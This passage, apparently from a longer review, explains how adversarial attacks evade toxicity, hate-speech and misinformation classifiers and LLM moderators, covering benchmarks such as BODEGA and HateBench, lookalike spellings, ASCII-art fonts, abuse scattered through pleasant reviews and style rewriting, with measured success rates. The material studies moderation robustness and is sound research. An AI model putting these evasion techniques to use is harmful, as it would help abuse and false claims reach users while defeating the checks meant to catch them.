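Both similarity measures in BODEGA can miss a change in meaning. One fact-checking item paired a Wikipedia passage about the 1986 film *Hannah and Her Sisters* with the claim that it is an American film from 1986. The attack changed the year in the claim to 1987, and the classifier changed its answer. The character similarity was above 0.99 because only one character out of roughly 260 was different. But the edit had made the claim false, so the classifier was right to change its answer.

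Przybyła and colleagues checked 80 altered texts by hand, the 20 highest-scoring from each task, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against the BiLSTM. They judged that 82.5% would keep their original label. Of the 14 that would not, eight were rumours, five were from fact checking, one was from hyperpartisan news and none were from propaganda. A long article repeats its slant throughout, so one odd word does little damage, whereas a factual claim can depend on a single name or number. Since the sample contained only the highest-scoring texts, the share that keep their label is probably lower among all the texts that changed the classifier's decision.

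*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a much harsher result from InCrediblAE, a competition in which six teams attacked classifiers on the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth about Covid-19 misinformation. The targets were the BiLSTM, BERT and a close relative of BERT called RoBERTa. The organisers had made RoBERTa harder to fool by training it on successful attacks, and they kept the model secret until a week before the deadline.

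The winning team, OpenFact, averaged a BODEGA score of 0.75, compared with 0.43 for BERT-ATTACK. The team combined several methods, trying the next when one failed to change the classifier's decision on a text (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*). They also let BERT-ATTACK try more replacement words by loosening its settings. This changed the classifier's decision more often in most tests, but some of the added words were further from the original meaning.

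The organisers then took 100 flipped texts from each team, all from fact checking against the hardened RoBERTa. Two annotators compared each text with its original to judge whether it kept its meaning, and a third settled disagreements. The last column gives each team's estimated attack success rate, which is its flip rate multiplied by the share of texts that kept their meaning.

| Team | BODEGA score | Flip rate | Meaning kept | Attack success rate |
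|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | 0.82 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.80 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | 0.71 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.66 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.51 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | 0.44 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

The two teams with the best automatic scores had the lowest attack success rates. They had replaced words, which in fact-checking often meant changing a date or a place. SINAI swapped characters for near-identical ones, which fooled the classifier only half the time but preserved the meaning of nearly every claim.

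These figures don't necessarily apply to other kinds of post. The organisers chose fact checking because small changes do the most damage to meaning there, whereas an insult may still be insulting after it loses several words. The annotators also disagreed fairly often (their agreement was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They judged whether two texts meant the same thing, with the differences highlighted, but a reader might understand a claim written in oddly shaped letters perfectly and still not believe it.

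### More queries, more flips

The TextTrojaners team later published a fuller study of its method, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025), which explains why it flips the labels of so many texts. A simpler attack changes the most influential word, keeps the best replacement and moves on to the next word, so an early choice can leave it with no way to flip the label. BeamAttack keeps several promising versions, perhaps 10 or 60. At every step it tries many changes to each version, including deleting a word, and keeps the versions that have moved the classifier's score furthest. Once enough versions flip the label, it picks the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

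BeamAttack flipped the classifier's decision on 97% of all the texts it attacked, with rates between 80% and 100% for individual pairings of task and classifier. Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. BERT-ATTACK flipped 70% of decisions on propaganda sentences against ordinary BERT, but only 32% against a RoBERTa model trained on BERT-ATTACK's own output. That training would have looked successful to anyone who tested only with BERT-ATTACK, but BeamAttack flipped 97% of the RoBERTa model's decisions on the same sentences.

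The attack needed more than 10,000 queries per sentence, and over 15,000 per thread for rumours. In a small trial on 30 propaganda sentences, keeping 10 candidate versions at a time took 531 queries on average and changed the classifier's decision on 93% of the sentences. Keeping 100 took about 16,500 queries and changed the decision on all of them, with somewhat better similarity scores. An attacker who could accept a few failures would choose the smaller search.

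BeamAttack is also the clearest example of why a flip rate means little by itself. Of the 100 fact-checking texts that people examined, 7 kept their meaning, 63 changed it and 30 made no sense. The attack changed a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to say that it "stopped being pants", which would be useless to someone spreading a false claim. The language model had suggested words that fit the gap grammatically, regardless of the word they replaced, and the search chose whichever changed the classifier's score most.

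### Fixed tests of difficult posts

Another way to test a classifier is to write difficult examples in advance. HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, contains 3,728 short posts in 29 groups, each testing one ability. Some groups contain hateful statements, and others contain harmless ones in very similar words, such as a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it. When a classifier fails on a group, its developers can see what kind of language it handles badly, which they could not see from an average over a large test set.

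DynaHate (Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing a classifier against users who adapt. Over four rounds, trained annotators wrote posts meant to trick a hate-speech model, and the researchers retrained the model on those posts before the annotators tried again. This produced about 40,000 labelled posts, and the later models were harder to fool.

But HateCheck and DynaHate stay the same whichever classifier is being tested. HateCheck includes misspelled hate speech, for example, but every classifier is tested on the same misspellings, whereas an attack program searches for alterations that work against the particular classifier it is attacking. DynaHate's annotators did adapt, but to the models of 2020 and 2021, so anyone who runs a new classifier on their posts today is using a fixed test. A classifier with a high score can cope with known difficulties, but the score doesn't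 measure how long an author would take to find a new one.

### HateBench and its follow-up

HateBench (Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed test with attacks that respond to the classifier. The fixed test contains 7,838 texts about 34 groups of people. Six language models wrote the texts, and people labelled each one as hateful or not. Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the study with newer systems in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026).

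On the fixed test, the nine detectors had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.94 on texts by GPT-3.5 but only between 0.57 and 0.75 on texts by GPT-4. F1 combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1. Part of the gap arises because F1, like accuracy, depends on the mix of texts, and about 72% of the GPT-3.5 texts were hateful, against 30% of the GPT-4 ones. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate on both sets would score 0.93 on the first and 0.84 on the second. Hate speech written by GPT-4 may also be harder to recognise.

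Becker and colleagues attacked three detectors, including a 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation model. They used 120 hateful texts that all three had caught. The table gives the flip rates for OpenAI's model.

| What the attack changes | Flip rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 67% | 94 |
| Characters and words | 78% | 138 |
| Words, using a thesaurus | 85% | 446 |
| Words, using similar words | 92% | 218 |
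| The same, but not the names of groups | 83% | 374 |
| The whole text, using a paraphrasing model | 92% | 14 |

These rates come from a fresh sample, which Becker and colleagues drew after finding a flaw in the original one. Shen and colleagues had selected texts that scored above 0.055 on OpenAI's older model but counted an attack as successful if the score fell below 0.37. Six of their 120 texts were already below 0.37 before any alteration, and other borderline texts needed only a small drop in score. On the original sample, the newer model's flip rates ran from 71% to 99%. Across OpenAI's model and another detector, the fresh sample gave rates about six points lower on average. The main finding held, but 120 texts are too few for differences of a few points to mean much, including the newer model's apparent improvement of about five points over the old one.

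Paraphrasing matches the highest flip rate in the table with 14 queries, but many of the paraphrases had lost the hatred or were aimed at a different group. In Shen and colleagues' original figures for Perspective API, paraphrasing flipped 82% of texts, but only 35% of the flipped texts that people checked were still equally hateful, which gives an attack success rate of about 29%. Changing characters flipped 78%, of which 76% were still equally hateful, for a success rate of about 59%. Paraphrasing probably did worse because the paraphrasing model's safety training led it to soften what it rewrote. A model without such training might do better.

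Becker and colleagues checked only ten texts per attack for meaning, so their figures on meaning are rough. They also used a language model to label the new hate speech they generated, and people who rechecked 900 of its labels agreed with 87.6% of them.

Attackers can also practise on a copy of the detector and submit only the finished text. Against OpenAI's model, this succeeded for between 21% and 35% of the fresh sample, again counting flips. The attack took one query per text, but that count excludes the thousands of other texts the attacker first had to run through the detector to train the copy.

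### Why a platform's proactive rate cannot reveal missed evasion

Platforms could run tests like these on their own classifiers, but they mostly publish a different kind of figure. Meta's "proactive rate" is the share of the content it acted on that its systems found before anyone reported it. Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026) puts the rate at 99.50% for spam on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, when the company removed 157 million pieces. Meta removed about 785,000 of those only after someone reported them.

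Let $F$ be the spam that the systems found first, $U$ the spam that Meta removed after a user's report, and $M$ the spam that nobody found. The proactive rate and the recall of the automatic systems are

$$\text{proactive rate} = \frac{F}{F+U} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{F}{F+U+M}$$

The proactive rate does not depend on $M$, so it would have been 99.5% whether Meta had missed nothing or another 157 million pieces. Meta's recall would have been 99.5% in the first case and just under 50% in the second.

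The proactive rate does fall when users notice and report evasion. Before the attack in the million-post example, the classifier caught 9,500 harmful posts and missed 500. If users report a tenth of the missed posts and the platform removes them, the proactive rate is 9,500 out of 9,550, or 99.5%. After the attack, the classifier misses 8,100 posts. If users still report a tenth of them, the rate falls to 70%, and the platform would presumably notice. But readers may not want to report a post that evades detection, because they enjoy it or believe the scam. If they report only ten of the 8,100, the proactive rate is 99.5% again, even though recall has dropped from 95% to 19%.

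For the same reason, comparing two proactive rates can mislead. Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, which is well below the rate for spam. Its systems may be worse at recognising scam advertisements than spam, or people may be more likely to report an attempt to cheat them than spam they scrolled past.

Meta's prevalence estimates can include some of $M$, because they come from labelled samples rather than removals. But if a reviewer doesn't understand a coded post and labels it harmless, the post is missing from those estimates too.

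## Why toxicity classifiers miss abuse that people can still read

A person reads a post as shapes on a screen, while a text classifier receives a sequence of numbers made from the post's characters. Changing the characters in a way that barely slows the reader can produce a very different sequence. The classifier may also have learned to react to certain words instead of what the post means, so it can miss abuse even when the sequence is unchanged.

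### From characters to a score

A computer stores a post as a list of character codes. Before a model such as BERT can use the list, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. Common words have their own entries, and the tokeniser splits other words into smaller pieces, each time taking the longest piece that fits.

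Suppose a small vocabulary contains "garden", "gard", "gar", "den", "ne" and every single letter. The tokeniser would handle three versions of a harmless word like this:

| What the user types | Tokens |
|---|---|
| garden | garden |
| gardne | gard, ne |
| g arden | g, a, r, den |

A reader recognizes the same word in all three spellings, two of which look like typos, but the model receives three sequences that have no token in common.

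The model then replaces each token with a long list of numbers that it learned in training. Successive layers adjust each list according to the tokens around it, which is how BERT can distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. A final step turns the result into a score. The numbers for "gard" and "ne" reflect all the words in which those pieces occurred during training, and most of those words had nothing to do with gardens. The model may still infer the user's meaning from the rest of the sentence, especially if its training data contained many similar misspellings.

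Older classifiers can't recover a misspelled word as a reader can. A word-based model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same placeholder, so it can't distinguish "gardne" from any other unknown word. A character-based model handles misspellings better because it counts short strings of letters. "Garden" contains the three-letter strings "gar", "ard", "rde" and "den", and "gardne" still contains the first two.

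### Words as shortcuts

Training teaches a classifier to match the labels people gave to comments. If most comments containing a certain insult are labeled "toxic", the classifier can easily match those labels by detecting the insult. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the labels in the training data but isn't what the labels describe.

Imagine a simple classifier that picks out posts about gardening. It adds up a weight for each word and converts the total $z$ into a score:

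$$z = b + \sum_i w_i \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Let the starting value $b$ be −1 and the weight of "garden" be 3. A post about a garden that contains the word has a total of 2 and scores 0.88. The post is still about a garden if the user misspells the word or adds two words typical of office email, each with a weight of −1.5, but either change lowers the total to −1 and the score to 0.27.

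Modern classifiers do more than add up weights, but tests have found similar behaviour in them. In February 2017, just after Google launched Perspective, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, negated nine toxic sentences from the service's website. "It's stupid and wrong" had scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. All nine negated sentences scored between 65% and 84%. A year later, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, added a swear word to "Food is amazing", which raised its Perspective score from 0.02 to 0.68.

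Classifiers can learn shortcuts from words for groups of people as well as from insults. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that most of the comments in Perspective's training data that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Those labels were mostly correct, but the model learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of toxicity and gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments that used them.

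A shortcut can make a classifier look better than it is. Gröndahl and colleagues tested whether hate-speech models would avoid flagging posts that were offensive but not hateful. Four models did so for only 23% to 40% of these posts, while a fifth did so for 89%. The fifth model's small vocabulary lacked, on average, over 40% of the words in each post, and the model had learned to associate its unknown-word placeholder with harmless text.

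The word that changes a classifier's decision isn't always offensive. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) gives the example of a comment comparing somebody's observations with those of "most imbeciles". When an attack program changed "observations" to "terms" and kept "imbeciles", the classifier's label changed from toxic to non-toxic. The paper reports that such attacks, made with full access to the model's internals, cut accuracy from between 78% and 86% to under 0.3%. However, the program found a successful change for only 33% to 69% of texts, depending on the model, so the near-zero accuracy appears to describe only those texts.

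The clearest evidence of a shortcut in a working product comes from AutoMod, the tool that the live-streaming site Twitch uses to hold back chat messages a streamer may not want. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod by sending more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private channels. The researchers then took 110 offensive posts that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110, although each post still made the same point.

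Shukla and colleagues also tested whether AutoMod blocks acceptable messages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write educational or affectionate sentences using 20 sensitive terms, which Twitch's rules allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these sentences at its strictest setting and 89.5% at a milder one.

### Changed spelling

Readers rarely need every letter to recognise a word. They use its overall shape, its sound, the rest of the sentence and a rough idea of what an angry stranger is likely to say. A classifier that depends on one offensive word loses most of its evidence when a changed spelling stops the tokeniser from producing that word.

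Hosseini and colleagues respelled the offensive words in their nine sentences or put punctuation or spaces inside those words. The sentences' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. A respelling that worked in one sentence usually worked in others, so a user could reuse it. Most random or misspelled words scored about 34% on their own, which suggests that Perspective treated the disguised insults much like any other unfamiliar word.

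When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018, after Google had updated the model, the same altered sentences scored between 0.38 and 0.94. Perspective is now in its last month of service, and once Jigsaw switches it off, outsiders will no longer be able to repeat either test. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examine what the closure means for research that used its scores as measurements.

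In the main part of their study, Gröndahl and colleagues tested seven published hate-speech models against six automatic attacks. Two of the models take characters as input and five take words. The table gives F1 scores on hateful posts for three of the seven models. A score of 0 means the model caught no hateful posts.

| Model and training data | Unaltered | Typos | Spaces removed | Common words added |
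|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Word-based (LSTM), tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word-based (CNN+GRU), tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Removing the spaces from a post turns it into one unknown word, so a word-based model recognizes nothing in it. English readers find such text annoying but can usually read it. A character-based model can still recognize most of the short character strings it uses, and loses only those that mark where words begin and end.

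AutoMod had the same weakness seven years later. Shukla and colleagues chose 50 sensitive phrases that it always blocked and had GPT-4o disguise each one in six ways. AutoMod caught between 0% and 42% of the disguised phrases, depending on the kind of disguise. The sample is small, but the drop from 100% is far too large to be chance. AutoMod did recognise a few very common slurs in five of the six forms. A platform can evidently guard against disguised forms of particular words, but disguised abuse that uses other words can still get through.

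Chinese gives people more ways to disguise abuse because many characters share a pronunciation. A reader can say the wrong character aloud and hear the right word, but the model receives a character with an unrelated meaning. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced about 30% of the characters in 4,582 Chinese posts, half of them offensive, with others that sound alike. In a second version, they replaced words with emoji. GPT-4o, the best of the models they tested, had an F1 score of 0.80 on the original posts, 0.73 with the sound-alike characters and 0.75 with emoji. When the instructions were in English instead of Chinese, its score on the emoji version was 0.62.

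Xiao and colleagues then gave the models the sound of the words, which human readers use, in the form of pinyin. Pinyin writes Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, so a word and its sound-alike look the same or nearly the same. Three smaller models that received only pinyin scored exactly the same on original and disguised posts, so the disguise no longer worked against them. But they scored between 0.61 and 0.64 on both, lower than they had scored on the disguised characters. Pinyin also makes an insult look like the innocent words that sound like it. When GPT-4o received both the characters and the pinyin, its score on disguised posts rose from 0.73 to 0.74.

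Some disguises fool classifiers more often than others, at least in Korean. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) trained a classifier on disguised posts, which misclassified 27% of posts respelled to sound the same, 35% of those with altered spacing or syllables, and 36% of those with inserted symbols and emoji. The classifier may handle respellings better because they follow regular patterns, while symbols can be inserted anywhere.

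### Added harmless text

An author can also leave an insult unchanged and surround it with friendly words, as spammers did to get past email filters.

Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding harmless words to a hateful post doesn't make it harmless, even though adding hateful words to a harmless post makes it hateful. Most classifiers learn a single score for the whole text, and nothing built into them accounts for this difference. The last column of the table above shows the result of adding between 10 and 50 common English words to each hateful post. The character-based model did worse on this test than one of the word-based models, because reading characters doesn't protect a model against the addition of real words.

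The attack in the paper's title removed the spaces from each post and added the word "love". The scores of the two character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55, and those of all five word-based models fell to 0.01 or less. After the same treatment, Perspective gave each of Hosseini's nine sentences a score below 0.40, low enough for the label "unlikely to be considered toxic". People could still read the sentences, and the added "love" did little to soften them.

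A reader effectively judges a post by its worst part. Suppose a post has one abusive sentence that would score 0.95 and nine pleasant ones that would score 0.05 each. The average is 0.14 but the maximum is 0.95, so a classifier that scored each sentence separately and kept the highest score would catch the post. But if that classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless ten-sentence posts. This method also depends on the abuse staying together in one sentence, which an author who controls the layout can prevent.

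### Visual layout

The drawing below is an example of ASCII art, which builds pictures out of ordinary characters.

```
#   #
#####
#   #
```

A reader sees a capital H, but a language model receives the rows one after another as a single sequence of tokens, such as a mark, some spaces, a mark, a line break and a run of marks. The upright strokes exist only because the rows line up, so the model would have to track each mark's position to detect them. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) adds that the tokeniser can group the characters around an upright stroke differently on every row, so even a straight line may not produce a regular pattern of tokens.

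Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024), in *Read Over the Lines*, wrote 26 toxic phrases in 269 ASCII-art fonts, chosen because people could read them easily. They tested ten language models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, and the attack succeeded every time. The models often misidentified the phrase as "hello". Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the open toxicity classifier Detoxify detected nothing toxic either.

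GPT-4o could at least recognise ASCII art, so a platform could block all of it, including harmless drawings. But Berezin and colleagues also designed two fonts that hide the art itself. One fills the large letters with ordinary prose, and GPT-4o processed the prose but never detected the letters. The other uses control markers reserved for language models' internal use, and GPT-4o recognised the result as art only 16% of the time.

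Training on ASCII art helped with the fonts the model was trained on. The attack success rate against Meta's larger LLaMA 3.1 model fell from 100% to 18% for ordinary fonts, but only to 96% for the two special ones. The model seems to have learned what certain fonts look like as text without learning to recognise letters in general. Attackers are also limited because the rows of ASCII art line up only in fixed-width fonts, which many comment boxes don't use.

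Yang and colleagues scatter an abusive message through harmless text, a method that needs no drawing. For the harmless text they used favourable reviews, of hotels or films for example. Six placements, three ways of dividing the message and six styles gave 108 combinations. In a first survey, 120 people compared pairs of examples and chose the one in which the abuse was easier to recognise. In a second, 250 people saw the best 21 combinations and had to type out any harmful words they found. The attack used ten combinations in which at least 80% of people had recognised the abuse.

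The researchers then tested the ten combinations on thirteen moderation systems. Detection fell below 1% when an attacker could try up to three versions of each message, stopping when one passed. At least 86% of people had recognised the message in each layout used. The table gives detection rates for a single attempt with the most readable layout, in which 92% of people recognised the message. The ranges in the first five rows cover five kinds of harm, and those in the last row cover four models.

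| System | Unaltered message | Disguised message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| Four BERT-type classifiers | 60–69% | 15–20% |

GPT-4o was much better than the BERT-type classifiers on the unaltered messages, but it caught fewer of the disguised ones. The older models may have done better on these because they use a shortcut, reacting strongly to single words. This layout keeps each abusive word whole, so those words can still trigger such a model. A model that relies on the overall meaning may miss the abuse because most of the text reads as a pleasant review.

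People in the surveys knew they were looking for harmful language, so the recognition rates apply to attentive readers, and somebody scrolling past a long review on a real platform would notice less. They weren't just guessing, since people reported harm only about 3% of the time in separate surveys with only harmless texts. Against Perspective, mixing the abuse into a review evaded detection about 70% of the time, and adding the most effective formatting raised this to 99%. Since the formatting affected the results, it presumably reached Perspective as extra codes in the text. A platform that removes those codes before scoring might do somewhat better than the table suggests.

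### Implied and coded meaning

Much abuse depends on a stereotype or a joke whose point the reader has to supply, just as anyone who hears "lovely weather" in a downpour understands it as a complaint. A classifier trained on labeled posts relies on wording that separates abusive posts from harmless ones, and these posts may contain very little of it.

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages in Shukla and colleagues' test. It caught 41% of those from DynaHate, 19% of those from a set of social media posts that every annotator had called offensive, and 6% and 7% of those in the two datasets of implied hate. A language model searched the missed posts for swear words and found none in about 90% of them.

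Making AutoMod stricter barely helped. On one of the implied-hate datasets, it caught 5.3% of hateful messages at its lowest active setting and 6.4% at its highest. The messages it missed evidently scored about the same as ordinary chat. If most of them had scored just below the threshold, lowering it would have caught many more.

AutoMod also evaluates each message separately. Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages, and it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless messages, and changing the order made no difference. A reader who has followed the conversation, by contrast, knows what "they" refers to or which question a "yes" answers.

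Even a careful reader may lack the knowledge needed to understand coded language. One offensive sentence in Xiao and colleagues' dataset contains a derogatory nickname that is also the name of a children's treat. GPT-4o interpreted the sentence as a humorous remark about the treat, but people who use Chinese social media every day recognised the insult. Users invent such terms partly to get past moderation, and they replace them when too many outsiders understand them.

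### Do LLM moderators close the gap?

The evidence suggests that large language models understand disguised abuse much as people do for some of the four classes of weakness, but not for all of them. It's reasonable to expect this understanding because the models are trained on an enormous amount of misspelled, sarcastic and coded writing, often alongside explanations of it.

The improvement is clearest with altered spelling. Berezin and colleagues compared their ASCII art attack with a simpler one that replaces characters with lookalikes. The simpler attack succeeded every time against the larger LLaMA 3.1 model, 41% of the time against GPT-4o and 28% of the time against o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Yang and colleagues tried three older attack programs that change letters or words, and GPT-4o missed between 8% and 10% of the altered messages. It had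 already missed up to 11% of unaltered messages in one category, so these programs achieved very little against it.

Language models also handle implied meaning much better than AutoMod does. Shukla and colleagues gave Twitch's written guidelines to seven open models and tested them on 10,000 messages from the same datasets, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues plot recall $R$ and F1 for each model, and on a balanced test these two numbers are enough to work out the precision $P$ and the false positive rate:

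$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

The model with the highest recall, 0.86, had an F1 score of 0.78, so its precision was about 71%, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless messages. Another model had a recall of 0.78 and an F1 score of 0.79, so it wrongly flagged about a fifth. AutoMod wrongly flagged about 16% across the full collection. The second model caught three times as much hate as AutoMod with only modestly more false flags. But most chat is harmless, so a filter that blocked a fifth of harmless messages would be unusable. The models may also have seen some of these public datasets during training, which would inflate their scores.

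The seven models didn't face authors who adapted to them, and the *EvoHarmBench* results show how much difference adaptation can make. Authors can keep looking for new disguises even when a moderator that interprets meaning makes the old ones less useful.

The effect of adding harmless text is harder to assess. A platform can instruct an LLM moderator to judge the worst part of a post, while older classifiers can't take instructions. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini still miss abuse mixed into a friendly review, but their most effective attack also changes the layout, so it doesn't show how the models would handle an intact insult at the end of a long, pleasant message.

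Layout remains the largest gap, and showing the moderator a picture of the post did not close it in a 2024 test. Berezin and colleagues gave models screenshots of large letters filled with prose, and the models still read only the prose. *Perceptual Gaps* suggests that image models may concentrate on small details, such as the edges of each character, and neglect the large shape the characters form. *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art Across Construction Modes* (2026) describes a scale above which moderators that receive images no longer detect the harmful word reliably. People have less trouble with large letters because they can ignore the small characters or step back from the screen.

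In Chinese, an author can change spelling and layout at once by splitting a character into parts that look like it when placed side by side. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested language-model moderators on text altered this way and traced their mistakes to three stages. Some models misread the visible characters, some read them but failed to recover the intended message, and some went wrong only in the final judgement. Better character recognition would fix the first kind of mistake but not necessarily the other two.

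A language model can learn a public code word from its training data or from an updated policy, but not a private one such as the choir's "kettle". To catch that post, the platform would need the conversation behind it or a report from someone who understood it.

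## Why misinformation detectors can be fooled by true-sounding text

Unlike an insult, a false statement may contain no sign of what is wrong with it. "The footbridge in Alderfold closed on Monday" reads the same whether or not the bridge closed. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give it the same label in both cases, so the label is wrong in one of them.

A text-only detector can learn what false stories usually look like. In its training data, they may be more sensational than true stories, cover different subjects or come from different websites. These differences are shortcuts, like the swear words a toxicity classifier relies on. An author can change a story's style without changing its claims.

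Suppose a test set contains 100 true and 100 false stories, and 80 of the false ones and 20 of the true ones are sensational. A detector that flags sensational writing labels 160 of the 200 correctly, an accuracy of 80%. If the people who wrote the false stories then rewrite them all in a sober style, the detector catches none of them and still flags the 20 sensational true ones. Its accuracy drops to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

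### What writing style reveals

People tend to write differently when they lie, so researchers have used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to detect deceptive text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* that this method stops working when a language model writes the text, because the model's style is the same whatever its user's motive.

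One study tested a detector based on Grover, a language model trained on news articles. In the first test, Grover added a sentence to each of a set of CNN articles to answer a question about the story, and people labelled these answers true or false. After training on examples, the detector told true answers from false ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of that accuracy came from answer length, because longer answers contain more statements and so more chances of a false one. A simple classifier that used only length reached 56%.

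The detector's accuracy rose to 83% when people had written the true answers, because it then only had to distinguish human writing from Grover's. In a related test, it identified 95% of articles correctly when the only difference was a single machine-written sentence at the end. It was much better at recognising whether a machine had written a sentence than whether the sentence was true.

In the second test, Schuster and colleagues barely changed the style of New York Times articles. They removed "not" or "no" from one statement and added it to another, and the detector's accuracy was 53%. With ten such changes per article, accuracy was still only 65%. Some of these edits may not have changed the meaning, though. Human readers also took many of the altered articles for genuine, and in those articles the added negation had changed the meaning only 60% of the time.

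A volunteer who did the first task without looking anything up scored an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, scored 0.84. With only one person in each condition, this is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that the information the detector lacks is outside the text.

Grover is long obsolete, but the argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on how well the model writes. If honest reporters and propagandists use the same writing assistant, proving that a machine wrote an article does little to show whether the article is true.

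### Restyling a false story

In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to restyle whole articles, making false stories resemble CNN's reporting and true stories resemble the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. They then tested 13 detectors on three datasets: PolitiFact and LUN, which are mostly political, and GossipCop, which covers celebrities. The table gives F1 scores before and after restyling for three of the 13 and for SheepDog, the detector they propose as a remedy.

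| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

LLaMA 2 had the largest fall, 38 points on a 100-point scale, on the LUN dataset. But part of each fall comes from true stories that were changed to look like tabloid articles. Someone hiding a false story didn't write those true stories and wouldn't need to change them.

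To train SheepDog, GPT-3.5 writes one sober and one sensational version of every training article. Training then minimises the sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{news}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}}$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second penalises the model when its prediction for either rewrite differs from its prediction for the original. The third makes the model also predict why a false story is false, choosing from reasons that a language model assigned beforehand, such as a lack of credible sources. Without the rewrites, the score on restyled LUN articles fell from 0.86 to 0.53, about the same as RoBERTa's, whereas removing the reasons lowered it by less than 0.01.

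SheepDog also beat the other detectors on unaltered LUN articles, where the best of the others scored 0.84. The LUN test articles come from different websites than the training articles, so learning the habits of particular publishers doesn't help a detector there. On the other two datasets, SheepDog's scores on unaltered articles were about the same as the best alternatives' scores.

GPT-3.5 wrote both the training copies and the test attacks, so SheepDog may have learned to ignore GPT-3.5's style in particular. SheepDog still cannot look anything up, so once it ignores style, it has to rely on the subject, how plausible the story sounds and what its language model learned in training.

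*MANTIS* (2026) found that changing just the style, emotional tone or framing of a post could switch a detector's verdict from fake to real, even though the core claim stayed the same. Its remedy is to train the detector on whichever rewrite of each article is most likely to fool it. *MANTIS* also warns that a detector trained to resist one kind of change may still fail on another. This is a problem for SheepDog, which trains only on changes of tone.

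Language models that judge articles without special training can also be confident when restyled text fools them. Singh (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three small open models on three datasets. Restyling made the models much less accurate, and the strongest attack made them less accurate than random guessing, but they stayed just as confident. A platform that sends only uncertain verdicts to a reviewer would therefore not send these errors.

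In Singh's tests, sensational or emotional rewrites did nearly all the damage to detector performance, and sober ones did little. This seems to conflict with the idea that a false story evades detection by sounding respectable. Emotional wording may have made true stories look false. If so, the attack would be more useful for discrediting someone else's accurate report than for hiding a false one.

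### Looking up the evidence

Evidence detectors avoid some of these problems by comparing a claim with outside documents. Suppose a post says that the Alderfold footbridge collapsed on Sunday and killed four people. A detector needs three parts to check this claim, and each can fail.

| Part | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Searches for documents and selects a few relevant sentences | A vaguely worded post brings up reports about another bridge |
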